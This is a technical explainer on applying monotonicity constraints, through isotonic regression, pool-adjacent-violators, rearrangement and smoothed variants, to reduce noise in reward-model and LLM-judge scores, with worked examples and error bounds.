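# Using known monotonicity constraints to denoise reward models and evaluation scores

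## Reward models, graders and orderings known in advance

Developers use scores to compare language models and to train them. In training, a model writes several answers to the same request, each answer receives a score, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores contain errors, but people often know something about the order they should follow, even when nobody knows the correct scores. For example, a program that passes four of five tests should not score lower than one that passes two. Statisticians call such a rule a monotonicity constraint, and they have methods for adjusting noisy scores to satisfy it. The adjustment can make the scores more or less accurate, depending on what kind of error they contain and whether the order is right.

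### What produces the scores

A reward model is trained to read a request (the prompt) and an answer, and to output one number that stands in for human or verified judgement of the answer. A common design is a language model with a small extra network on top that outputs the number. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes using reward models to select training data, to guide the training of another model, and to pick the best of several answers while a user waits. The model that produces the answers, and may be trained on their scores, is called the policy.

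The training data are usually comparisons. Annotators see two answers to one prompt and choose the better one. The Bradley–Terry formula, from 1952, ties such choices to scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives this loss in full.

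The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no probability, and comparisons fix the scores only up to a constant. If annotators always compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant, and a 6 on one prompt may not mean the same as a 6 on another. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, therefore treat Bradley–Terry scores as meaningful only within one prompt. Each score is also based on little evidence. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that a typical answer appears in a single comparison, whereas each chatbot in a public voting arena appeared in more than 26,000 on average.

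Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model used to pick the best answer only needs to rank answers correctly, because any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward gives the same top answer. When a policy is trained on the scores, the size of the gaps between them also matters. In the method Agnihotri and Kapoor used, each answer's weight in the update is its reward minus the average reward of its group, so a gap that is too wide makes the update too large.

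A verifier checks correctness by rule. It may run a test suite, match a final answer against a reference or check a formal proof. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists three advantages: a program returns the same score every time, it costs almost nothing to run, and when the check is itself the goal, the policy can't score well without meeting that goal. Verifiers can still be wrong, since a test suite can pass a faulty program. They also need something definite to check, so they don't suit partial credit or most open-ended writing.

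A language-model judge is a language model that reads the prompt, the answer and a description of what counts as good, then replies with a score or a verdict. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 replaced reward models that output a single number with a judge that works from written criteria, and that the developers of Kimi K3 use a judge that ranks candidates in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Judges that score in whole numbers often give two answers the same score. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found ties in 27% of cases on a benchmark of command-line tasks. They reduced the ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. They call the result a verifier, though by the usual division it is a judge. "Grader" is the general word for anything that scores outputs, including human raters.

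### Noise and bias

A simple model splits a grader's score into parts:

observed score = true value + bias + noise.

The error in a score consists of noise, which is random and averages out to zero, and bias, such as a judge's tendency to favour long answers, which persists when the grading is repeated.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured the scatter directly. Two older OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority, but the median task had a rate of only 4% to 6%, while the worst reached 56%. Yagubyan chose pairs of close quality as a stress test. He also shuffled the order of the two answers, so some of the 13.6% may be a preference for whichever answer came first.

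Bias can be much larger. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges mark 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average, although all 12 correlated about equally well with human marks (.47 to .56). Repeating the calls made each judge's marks more stable but no more accurate. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, shows the same pattern on a smaller scale: scores varied two to four times as much between three judges as between ten runs of one judge.

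Adding judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the standard formula. If each of k judges has an error of variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, their average has an error of variance σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k], which never falls below ρσ² however large k grows. Averaging twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 reduces bias about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would. It also cuts the standard deviation of their independent noise to 0.29 of one judge's, so the panel's scores look precise but are nearly as biased as a single judge's.

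A known order adds information that mainly helps reduce noise. If a harsh judge takes 200 points off every essay, every pair keeps its order, so the adjustment can't detect the penalty. The same is true of a bias that exaggerates the gaps between good and bad answers. Only a bias that runs against the order is detectable, such as a preference for longer programs when the weakest programs are the longest. Even then, the order shows that some scores are wrong but not why.

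The noise that matters here is error that varies from one answer to the next, rather than between runs on the same answer. A reward model normally gives an answer the same score every time, so rerunning it does not reveal this noise. Its errors can still be haphazard across answers, too high on one and too low on its neighbour, and a known ordering can help reduce them.

### Orders, chains and monotone functions

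The notation i ⪯ j means that item j should score at least as high as item i. A partial order is a set of such statements in which i ⪯ j and j ⪯ k together imply i ⪯ k, and no two different items can each be ranked above the other. A cycle of statements (A above B, B above C, C above A) therefore either contains a mistake or means that all three items tie and count as one. The order is partial because some pairs of items may not be ranked.

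The standard example of a partial order is the componentwise order, which *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019) uses as its key case. If we describe each program by two numbers, tests passed and a readability rating, a program with (4, 5) ranks above one with (3, 2) because it is higher on both. Programs with (4, 2) and (3, 5) are not comparable, because each is higher on one number. A chain is an order in which every pair is comparable, so the items form a single line from worst to best.

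*Improved Prediction and Network Estimation* (2021) defines a set of scores as isotonic, meaning that it respects the order, if the score for i is no higher than the score for j whenever i ⪯ j. Ties are allowed. Monotonicity is the same idea applied to a function. *Differentiable Neural Networks with RePU Activation* (2023) calls a function f of several inputs non-decreasing if f(u) ≤ f(v) whenever no input in u exceeds the matching input in v.

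None of these definitions involves distance. Knowing that one answer is at least as good as another, but not by how much, is ordinal side information. It is less informative than a trusted score but often far easier to get.

### Three constraints with one name

The word "monotone" covers requirements that do quite different jobs.

The most direct constraint is an order over particular items. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected a model's scores from 1 to 5 for videos of robots at work and for answers to questions about the videos, along with the same model's pairwise comparisons of those items. In 20.15% of the pairs, the scores and the comparison put the two items in opposite orders. The researchers kept the comparisons, ranked each group of items from worst to best and changed the scores to match the ranking. The constraint covers only those items, so a new video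 has no rank until it is compared with the others.

A calibration map converts a grader's raw score into the human or verified outcome to expect at that score, such as the probability that the answer is correct. If the map is non-decreasing, a higher raw score never converts to a lower expected outcome. Agnihotri and Kapoor use the map r = σ(a · logit(p) + b), where p is their judge's raw probability that an answer is correct and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). They fitted a and b to 1,024 answers whose correctness they knew. The map is increasing as long as a is positive. With the illustrative values a = 0.5 and b = 0, a raw 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a raw 0.6 becomes 0.55, which makes an overconfident judge's probabilities less extreme without changing how it ranks the answers.

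The robot researchers overruled the grader's ranking, whereas fitting a non-decreasing calibration map keeps the ranking and changes only the scores. If the grader put two answers in the wrong order, the map can make them tie but can't reverse them. Someone who confuses the two constraints may therefore choose a method that preserves the ranking errors they wanted to remove.

Monotonicity in a named input requires that the score never fall when that input rises and all other inputs stay fixed. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), a judge marks each criterion in a written rubric as met or unmet. The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria, and every weight is positive. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, for example, marking the criterion of weight 2 as met adds a third of the full score, regardless of the other marks. The score is monotone in the judge's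 marks for every possible answer, but if the judge overlooks a criterion that an answer meets, that answer can still score lower than a worse one.

### Where an order comes from

Verification gives the most repeatable orderings because a test suite produces the same pass count on every run, provided the program behaves the same way each time.

Comparisons by people or by judges are available for almost any task, but they are noisy too. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators err more often when two answers are close in true quality. This is plausible, and it is a problem because scores are most likely to need correction on close pairs. Comparisons can also form cycles, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Wang and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of their groups and had experts relabel them, but their groups had at most three items, and larger groups leave more room for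 contradictions.

Experts can rank a whole set of items at once. For example, a scientist who submits four papers to a conference may know how they rank in quality, and the organizers can check the reviewers' scores against that ranking.

Time gives an order within a single task, since a robot clearing a table should be further along at minute three than at minute one. This order fails when the robot loses progress, for example by dropping a plate. Kwok and colleagues found that their grader's scores for successive moments of robot tasks had an average correlation of 0.966 with the order of those moments.

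Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the usual rubric reward as a weighted sum of criterion scores. If no weight is negative, an answer that does at least as well as another on every criterion should score at least as high. If one answer is clearer and the other more complete, the criteria alone don't order them, and their ranking depends on the weights.

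### Six answers to one programming task

This small example illustrates the methods that follow. A language model writes six programs for the same task. Each program runs against the same five tests, and a separate grader scores it out of 10 without seeing the test results.

| Answer | Tests passed | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 3 |
| E | 4 | 7 |
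| F | 5 | 9 |

Ranking the answers by tests passed gives the chain A ⪯ B ⪯ C ⪯ D ⪯ E ⪯ F. The scores agree with this chain in 12 of the 15 pairs. The other three are the pairs among B, C and D, which score 5, 4 and 3 respectively, although C passes one more test than B and D passes one more than C.

Using the chain involves a judgement about the tests. If C passes the one test that B passes plus another, there is strong reason to think C is at least as good as B. But if B passes only the hardest test and C only the two easiest, ranking C at least as high as B depends on treating all tests as equal. A more cautious order would compare two programs only when one passes every test that the other passes, and it might leave B and C unordered.

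Even a correct chain doesn't show which scores are wrong. The grader may have scored B too high or D too low, or made smaller errors on all three. Isotonic regression replaces the grader's scores with the closest set that respects the chain.

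## Isotonic regression and related estimators

Isotonic regression takes a list of scores and an order, and finds the scores that respect the order with the smallest sum of squared changes. If y₁, …, yₙ are the observed scores and θ₁, …, θₙ are the adjusted ones, the problem is:

minimise Σ (yᵢ − θᵢ)² subject to θᵢ ≤ θⱼ whenever i ⪯ j.

The six programs have scores (2, 5, 4, 3, 7, 9), which are out of order at B, C and D. Lowering B and C to 3 would restore the order with a total squared change of 2² + 1² = 5, and so would raising C and D to 5. Setting all three to 4 gives the smallest possible total, 1² + 0² + 1² = 2.

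The method dates from the 1950s. Busing's *Monotone Regression* (2022) traces the usual algorithm to a 1955 paper by Ayer, Brunk, Ewing, Reid and Silverman. Around the same time, Brunk studied the maximum-likelihood version of the problem, which is equivalent to least squares when the noise is normal with equal variance. Kruskal made the algorithm well known in 1964 by using it in multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map using only a ranking of how similar they are. Barlow, Bartholomew, Bremner and Brunk wrote a book on the subject in 1972.

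### Projection onto a cone

A list of six scores is a point in six-dimensional space. The points that respect a given order form a convex cone: multiplying such a list by a positive number leaves the order intact, and so does averaging two such lists. Isotonic regression moves the observed point to the nearest point of this cone, an operation called projection. Guntuboyina and Sen (2017), in *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression*, state the two standard facts about it. There is exactly one nearest point θ̂, and it is the only point of the cone that satisfies

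Σ (yᵢ − θ̂ᵢ)(θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ) ≤ 0 for every θ in the cone.

The inequality gives a check of the answer above. The differences between the observed and adjusted scores are (0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0), so the sum reduces to θ_B − θ_D, which can't be positive if D must score at least as high as B. The inequality also implies that if the true values follow the order, the adjusted scores are at least as close to them as the observed scores.

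### The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm

On a chain, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm (PAVA) finds the projection by going through the scores from the bottom of the order to the top and averaging neighbours that are out of order. It runs as follows on the six programs.

1. A scores 2 and B scores 5, which is in order.
2. C scores 4, less than B, so B and C form a block with value 4.5.
3. D scores 3, less than 4.5, so D joins the block, and the value becomes (5 + 4 + 3)/3 = 4. This is still above A's score of 2.
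4. E scores 7 and F scores 9, and both are in order.

The result is (2, 4, 4, 4, 7, 9). Step 3 averages the original scores of B, C and D. Averaging 4.5 and 3 instead would give 3.75, which is wrong because it would give D as much weight as B and C together.

Sometimes a new block's mean falls below that of the block before it, and the algorithm has to merge the two. Busing works through the scores 8, 4, 8, 2, 2, 0, 8. The first two pool to 6. The next four pool to 3, which is lower than 6, so the two blocks merge and all six items get 4. The last item keeps its 8. Different implementations merge blocks in different orders, but they all reach the same answer because the solution is unique.

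There is also an explicit formula for each adjusted score on a chain, the min-max formula:

θ̂ⱼ = min over v ≥ j of [ max over u ≤ j of the average of yᵤ, …, yᵥ ].

C's score is calculated from the average scores of all runs of neighbouring programs that include C. For each possible end of a run, one choice of start gives the highest average, and C's score is the lowest of these highest averages.

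| Run ends at | Starts at A | Starts at B | Starts at C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3.67 | 4.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| D | 3.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| E | 4.2 | 4.75 | 4.67 | 4.75 |
| F | 5 | 5.6 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

The lowest entry in the last column is 4, from the run B to D, which is the block that PAVA found.

A graph of the scores' running totals, which are 0, 2, 7, 11, 14, 21 and 30, shows the same thing. A string stretched tightly underneath the points touches all of them except the totals after B and C, where it runs straight from 2 to 14. The string's slopes are 2, 4, 4, 4, 7 and 9.

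### Properties of the fit

The adjusted scores form a step function in which each pooled block takes the average of its original scores. The original scores determine where the blocks begin and end, so the user has no tuning parameter to choose. Guntuboyina and Sen point out that this is unusual among methods that don't assume a formula for the underlying curve.

Pooling preserves the mean. The six scores add up to 30 before and after pooling, so a training method that subtracts the group's average reward subtracts the same number either way. A constant bias, such as a harsh judge's, therefore remains in the scores after pooling.

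Pooling creates ties. The grader gave B, C and D three different scores, but the fit gives them all the same score, even though the known order only requires C to score at least as high as B, and D at least as high as C. A policy trained on the adjusted scores therefore gets the same reward for B as for D. The tie shows only that the grader's scores give no support for the known order, and the three programs may still differ in quality.

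An item that is in order with every other item keeps its score, so A, E and F are unchanged, whether or not the grader was right about them. But one very inaccurate score can change many others. If the grader had given F a 0 instead of a 9, the algorithm would pool B through F at 3.8.

Minimising absolute changes instead of squared ones limits this damage, because the block values become medians. B, C and D would stay at 4 when F's original value is 0, but E and F could take any common value from 4 to 7 with the same total absolute change. Stout (2021), in *L_p Isotonic Regression Algorithms Using an L_0 Approach*, notes that the best fit is always unique for squared error but not for absolute error.

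The fit depends on the distances between scores, even though the constraints specify only an order. If we took logarithms of the scores before pooling and converted back afterwards, B, C and D would get 3.91 instead of 4. Adding the same constant to every score does no harm. But if a reward model's scores are offset by a different constant for each prompt, a chain that mixes answers to different prompts will pool scores that aren't comparable.

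### Weights and missing scores

Weights let more reliable scores count for more. The fit then minimises Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − θᵢ)², and each block gets the weighted average of its scores. If noise is the only error, a sensible weight is one divided by the noise variance, so an average of three independent gradings gets three times the weight of a single one. If B's 5 were such an average, the block of B, C and D would get (3 × 5 + 4 + 3)/5 = 4.4. Weighted fits preserve the weighted mean, and *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) notes that weights don't change how the running time grows.

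An item that nobody has graded can also be included with a weight of zero if its place in the order is known. The order then limits its adjusted score to a range but does not determine its exact value. Pastukhov (2026), in *A generalized lasso formulation of weighted and regularized (nearly-)isotonic regression on graphs*, discusses a remedy from earlier work on grids with empty cells, which is to add a small penalty on squared differences between neighbours. This makes the solution unique and fills the gaps smoothly.

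Several programs often pass the same number of tests. We can force their scores to be equal by replacing them with a single item that has their average score and combined weight. Or we can leave them unordered among themselves, so that each score only has to fall between those of the programs that passed fewer tests and those that passed more. The second option keeps more of the grader's information and is safer unless the tests measure everything that matters.

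For a new item, such as a seventh program that passes three tests, Guntuboyina and Sen use the highest adjusted score among the items ranked at or below it, which is 4 here. Any value between the adjusted scores of the items just below and just above it would also respect the order, so people often interpolate instead.

### Running time and partial orders

Once the items are sorted, PAVA's running time on a chain is proportional to the number of items n. Each merge removes one block, so there can be at most n − 1 merges. Busing warns that the running time can grow with n² if an implementation rewrites every score in a block after each merge.

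When outcomes are 0 or 1, as in the version of PAVA that *Omnipredicting Single-Index Models with Multi-Index Models* (2024) describes, each block's value is the fraction of ones in it, so PAVA is a natural way to turn a grader's raw scores into probabilities of being correct.

A partial order does not have to rank all the programs in a single sequence. For example, the cautious order leaves B and C unordered. Suppose D passes every test that either of them passes. With the original scores, the cautious order gives the same result as the chain, because B and D pool at 4 and C already has a 4. But if the grader had given C a 2, the chain would pool all three programs at 3.33, while the cautious order would pool only B and D, at 4, and leave C at 2. The adjusted scores are still block averages, but the blocks no longer have to be runs of neighbours. *Accelerating the pool-adjacent-violators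 algorithm for isotonic distributional regression* (2020) uses the matching min-max formula, which replaces the runs with overlaps between a lower set, containing everything ranked below any of its members, and an upper set, containing everything ranked above any of its members.

To compute the fit, we can draw the order as a graph with one arrow for each direct comparison, leaving out comparisons that follow from others. The task is then a quadratic program (a squared objective with linear constraints), which general-purpose software can solve. Guntuboyina and Sen say that such software easily handles around 100,000 scores in many problems of this kind, but slows down badly when the number of constraints approaches n².

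Specialised algorithms are faster. For n items and m arrows, Stout cites an exact method based on maximum flow (how much material a network of pipes can carry) that takes time proportional to nm log(n²/m). Kyng, Rao and Sachdeva (2015), in *Fast, Provable Algorithms for Isotonic Regression in all ℓ_p-norms*, reduced this to about m^1.5, ignoring logarithms. Chen, Kyng and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time*, reached m^(1+o(1)), which is almost proportional to m. With 10,000 items and 20,000 arrows, nm is 200 million, m^1.5 is about 2.8 million and m is 20,000. These figures leave out constants, which can be large, so the algorithm with the lowest figure isn't necessarily the fastest in practice.

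Orders based on two ratings, such as tests passed and readability, are easier to handle if the items form a grid. Busing describes a method that alternates between applying PAVA along the rows and along the columns until the values settle. Stout, in *Overview of My Papers on Shape-Constrained Regression*, writes that two-dimensional grids also allow dynamic programming, which builds the solution up from smaller problems, but that this is impossible with three or more dimensions. Any of these methods will do for a handful of answers to one prompt, but running time becomes a concern when the order covers many thousands of items.

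### Rearrangement

Isotonic regression is one of several ways to use a known order. The table shows the results of applying it and three alternatives to the six programs. The scores in every row average 5.

| Method | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's scores | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Isotonic regression | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Rearrangement | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
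| Nearly-isotonic, λ = 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 7 | 9 |
| Smoothed monotone, μ = 1 | 3.04 | 4.08 | 4.21 | 4.54 | 6.42 | 7.71 |

Rearrangement sorts the scores and reassigns them in the known order, so B and D swap. It keeps the whole distribution of scores, not just the mean, and creates no new ties. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2008) proved in *Improving Point and Interval Estimates of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement* that if the true values follow the order, sorting never increases the total error. This holds for squared error, absolute error and other powers. Isotonic regression has the same guarantee, and so does any weighted average of the two fits.

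Whether rearrangement or pooling is better depends on how steeply the true values rise. Suppose two scores are out of order by r points, and the second item is truly better by g points. Swapping the scores reduces the total squared error by 2rg, and pooling them reduces it by r²/2 + rg, so swapping is better when g is more than r/2. B and D are out of order by 2 points, so swapping them is better if D truly beats B by more than 1 point. Rearrangement therefore suits items with large real differences in quality, while pooling suits items of similar quality with noisy scores. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest averaging the two fits when the truth is probably in between.

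Rearrangement handles fewer kinds of order than isotonic regression. On a grid of two ratings, it sorts along one rating and then the other. The result can depend on which rating is sorted first, but averaging the results of both sequences avoids an arbitrary choice. For an irregular partial order, there is no obvious way to sort.

### Nearly-isotonic regression

Tibshirani, Hoefling and Tibshirani proposed nearly-isotonic regression in 2011. It replaces the constraint with a penalty:

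minimise ½ Σ (yᵢ − θᵢ)² + λ Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ₊₁)₊.

(x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so the penalty applies only where a score falls from one item to the next. With λ = 0 the scores don't change. As λ rises from 0 to 1, B falls to 5 − λ and D rises to 3 + λ, while C stays at 4. For λ ≥ 1, all three equal 4 and the result is the isotonic fit. Pastukhov shows that for any partial order, the penalized fit equals the isotonic fit once λ is large enough.

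An equivalent version limits the total size of the falls. The original scores fall by 2 points between B and D, and a limit of 1 point gives the fit in the table. *Estimating Piecewise Monotone Signals* (2019) describes a modified form of PAVA that computes the solution for every λ in one run, but the user still has to choose a value of λ.

The penalty is useful when the order is right in general but not for every pair. Fu and Narasimhan, in *Near Isotonic and Near Convex Regression*, apply it to yearly global temperatures, which have risen over the long run but not every year. Pastukhov also allows a different penalty for each comparison, so a user could strictly enforce an order backed by a formal proof and loosely enforce one based on an annotator's preference. A later section considers when a penalty works better than a strict constraint.

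### Smoothed monotone fits

If quality rises gradually, the flat blocks and sudden jumps of isotonic regression are artefacts. One way to avoid them is to keep the order constraint and add a penalty on squared differences:

minimise Σ (yᵢ − θᵢ)² + μ Σ (θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ)² subject to θ₁ ≤ … ≤ θₙ.

Setting μ = 1 removes the tie among B, C and D, but also raises A by about a point and lowers F by 1.29, although neither was out of order. The penalty shrinks large real differences as well as noise, so it is a poor choice for six answers of very different quality. It makes more sense for a long chain or a calibration map, where neighbouring points should have similar values.

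Other methods separate the two steps. Mammen in 1991 studied smoothing the data first and applying isotonic regression afterwards. Guntuboyina and Sen describe the reverse, which spreads each jump of the isotonic fit f̂ over a width h:

f̌(x) = ∫ K((x − s)/h) df̂(s),

where K rises from 0 to 1. Each jump becomes a gradual climb, so the result can't fall anywhere. Ramsay's 1988 method instead fits a smooth curve made of increasing pieces called I-splines. All of these require a choice of how much to smooth.

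### Unimodal and convex regression

Sometimes the known shape isn't a steady rise. A grader's scores might go up with the length of an answer until it is long enough, and then go down. Unimodal regression finds the closest scores that rise to a peak and then fall:

θ₁ ≤ … ≤ θₘ ≥ θₘ₊₁ ≥ … ≥ θₙ.

If the position m of the peak is known, two isotonic fits are enough, one increasing and one decreasing. Otherwise we try every position and keep the best fit. Fitting each position from scratch takes time proportional to n², but Stout found a way to reuse the work from one position to the next, which makes the total time linear in n. The best fit may not be unique. For the scores 1, 0, 1, both (1, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 1) have a squared error of 0.5, and no single-peaked fit has a smaller error.

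Convex regression requires that, for measured inputs x₁ < … < xₙ, the slopes (θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ)/(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) never decrease, and the fit consists of straight segments. Reversing the inequality gives concave regression, which suits diminishing returns, such as when each extra hour of work on a program is expected to help less than the one before. Hildreth used concave regression in the 1950s to estimate how a farm's or factory's output depends on its inputs. Knowing only the order of the inputs is not enough for either method, because the slopes depend on the distances between them. Fitting is also slow with several inputs. Guntuboyina and Sen reported in 2017 that general-purpose solvers became too slow at about 300 observations, while a specialised method handled about 5,000 observations with 10 inputs in half an hour on a laptop.

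### The monotone single-index model

The methods so far start from a known order or shape. The monotone single-index model applies when we know which features matter but not how to weigh them against each other. It assumes

y = m(β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d) + noise,

where x₁, …, x_d are the features, the weights β are unknown, and m is an unknown non-decreasing function. For an answer marked on several criteria, the features would be the marks. The estimated weights can then rank answers that the componentwise order leaves unranked.

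Fitting the model means choosing β and m together to minimise the squared error. The length of β is fixed at 1, because doubling all the weights and stretching m to match would give the same predictions. For any given β, the weighted sums order the items in a chain, and PAVA finds the best m. Finding the best β is much harder, since the error can have several local minima. The usual procedure alternates between the two steps. Guntuboyina and Sen note that nobody has proved that it converges even to a local minimum.

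The model is monotone in the weighted sum but not necessarily in each feature, so its name can mislead. If the fitted weight on clarity is negative, a clearer answer will get a lower score, other things being equal. When the direction of each criterion is known, the fit should also require nonnegative weights.

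## How much error a correct ordering removes

If the true values follow the imposed order, isotonic regression never increases the total squared error. How much the error falls depends on how close the items are in true quality, how many there are, and how many pairs the order covers.

### The basic guarantee

Let y be the observed scores, θ* the true values and θ̂ the adjusted scores, and let ‖·‖² stand for a sum of squares. Expanding the square gives:

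‖y − θ*‖² = ‖y − θ̂‖² + ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² + 2 Σ (yᵢ − θ̂ᵢ)(θ̂ᵢ − θ*ᵢ).

The projection inequality, Σ (yᵢ − θ̂ᵢ)(θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ) ≤ 0, holds for every list θ that respects the order. If the order is correct, θ* is such a list, so the last sum in the expansion can't be negative. Dropping it leaves:

‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ ‖y − θ*‖² − ‖y − θ̂‖².

The error falls by at least the squared size of the correction. This holds for any noise, and for partial orders as well as chains. Users can calculate this minimum reduction without knowing the true values, because the size of the correction depends only on the observed and adjusted scores.

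Suppose the true values of the six programs are (1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8). The grader's scores (2, 5, 4, 3, 7, 9) have errors of (1, 2, 0, −2, 0, 1), with a sum of squares of 10. The adjusted scores (2, 4, 4, 4, 7, 9) have errors of (1, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1), with a sum of squares of 4. The squared size of the correction is 2, so the squared error was guaranteed to fall by at least 2. It fell by 6 because D is better than B. If B and D had been equally good, it would have fallen by exactly 2.

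The guarantee applies to the total squared error, and the error on an individual item can still increase. In the earlier variant where the grader gives F a 0, pooling B through F at 3.8 reduces the total squared error from 73 to 31, but E, which the grader had scored correctly at 7, ends up 3.2 points too low.

### Items of equal quality

An order helps most when the items are equally good and only noise separates their scores. Chatterjee, Guntuboyina and Sen (2015), in *On Risk Bounds in Isotonic and Other Shape Restricted Regression Problems*, give an exact result for this case. If n items on a chain have the same true value and independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², the expected total squared error after isotonic regression is

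σ²(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

Before the adjustment, the expected total squared error is nσ², so the fraction that remains is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n. The table compares this with the fraction that would remain if we knew the items were equal and gave each one the average score.

| Items | Error left, order known | Error left, equality known |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 52% | 25% |
| 10 | 29% | 10% |
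| 100 | 5.2% | 1% |

For two items with the same true score, the total squared error splits into an error in the average of the two scores and an error in their difference, each contributing σ² on average. Half the time the scores come out in the wrong order, and pooling then removes the error in the difference by setting the difference to zero. The expected total therefore falls from 2σ² to 1.5σ².

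For longer chains, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is also the expected number of pooled blocks. Averaging a fixed block of b items leaves each item with an error variance of σ²/b, which adds up to σ² for the whole block, so fewer blocks mean less total error. With 100 equal items, the fit has about five blocks on average.

The benefit of enforcing the correct order shrinks quickly as the true gaps widen. For two items whose true values differ by one standard deviation of the noise, 83% of the error remains. At two standard deviations 94% remains, and at three 98.5%. With gaps that wide, the scores are almost always in the right order already, so the constraint rarely changes them.

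According to Guntuboyina and Sen, when the noise on a longer chain is small compared with the gaps, each group of equal items behaves like a separate chain, and the ordering between groups removes no error. For ten items in two groups of five, the fraction of error that remains is 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/10, or 46%. If all ten items differ, each group has one item and all the error remains.

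A known order is therefore most useful for many answers of similar quality, although annotators probably make the most ranking mistakes on these.

### Long chains

On a long chain whose true values rise gradually, isotonic regression works like averaging each score with its neighbours. Suppose the true values rise steadily by a total of V across n items, and each score has noise variance σ². Averaging m neighbouring scores reduces the noise variance to σ²/m, but their true values differ by up to about mV/n, so averaging can also add a squared error of about (mV/n)². The two errors balance when m is about (σn/V)^(2/3), and each is then about (σ²V/n)^(2/3). With 1,000 items and a total rise of 10σ, averaging about 22 scores works best.

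Isotonic regression chooses its blocks without being told V or σ, and it still achieves this rate. The bound that Guntuboyina and Sen give for the average squared error per item is

C(σ²V/n)^(2/3) + Cσ² log(en)/n,

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the data and e is about 2.718. The part that contains V is the cost of following a gradual rise. If the total rise stays fixed, it shrinks like n^(−2/3), so eight times as many items cut it to a quarter. The logarithmic part is what remains when V is zero, and it matches the harmonic sum for equal items. The bound holds for any independent, identically distributed noise with mean zero and finite variance. Over a wide range of V, no other method has a worst-case error that shrinks faster.

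The error is much smaller when quality changes in a few jumps. For example, a long chain of programs might consist of broken ones followed by working ones, with little difference within each group. If the true values form k constant pieces and the noise is Gaussian, the average squared error is at most

(σ²k/n) log(en/k).

For 1,000 items in two pieces, this bound is 1.4% of the original error. If the location of the jump were known, averaging the scores on each side would reduce the error to 0.2%. The bound includes a logarithm because the jump has to be found from the scores. If the true values only roughly form k pieces, the bound increases by their average squared distance from the nearest k-piece staircase.

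Some of that extra error is avoidable. Gao, Han and Zhang (2018) proved in *On Estimation of Isotonic Piecewise Constant Signals* that the best achievable rate for two or more pieces is (σ²k/n) log log(16n/k), and that ordinary isotonic regression can't reach it because it creates too many small steps. Their method limits the number of steps and uses a penalty to choose the limit. For 1,000 items and two pieces, log(en/k) is 7.2 and log log(16n/k) is 2.2. The two bounds have different constants, so this ratio is only a rough guide to the possible improvement.

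Errors at the ends of the chain are larger than these averages. By the min-max formula, the top item's adjusted score is the highest average among all runs that end with it. One of those runs is the item alone, so its adjusted score is never lower than its original score. If the noise averages out to zero, the top item's adjusted score is therefore too high on average, and by the same argument the bottom item's is too low. For two equally good items, each bias is 0.28 standard deviations of the noise. Guntuboyina and Sen note that the fit at the ends doesn't converge to the truth even as n grows, because few constraints apply there. This is a problem for a reward because training usually encourages the top answer most.

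### Orders based on several criteria

An order based on several ratings leaves many pairs uncompared, so it removes less noise. *Isotonic regression in general dimensions* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studies the componentwise order for items on a regular grid with d ratings. The table gives the worst-case rates, ignoring logarithmic factors, for true values within a fixed range.

| Ratings | Average squared error shrinks like | Increase in n that cuts error to a tenth |
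|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−2/3) | 32-fold |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 100-fold |
| 3 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000-fold |
| 5 | n^(−1/5) | 100,000-fold |

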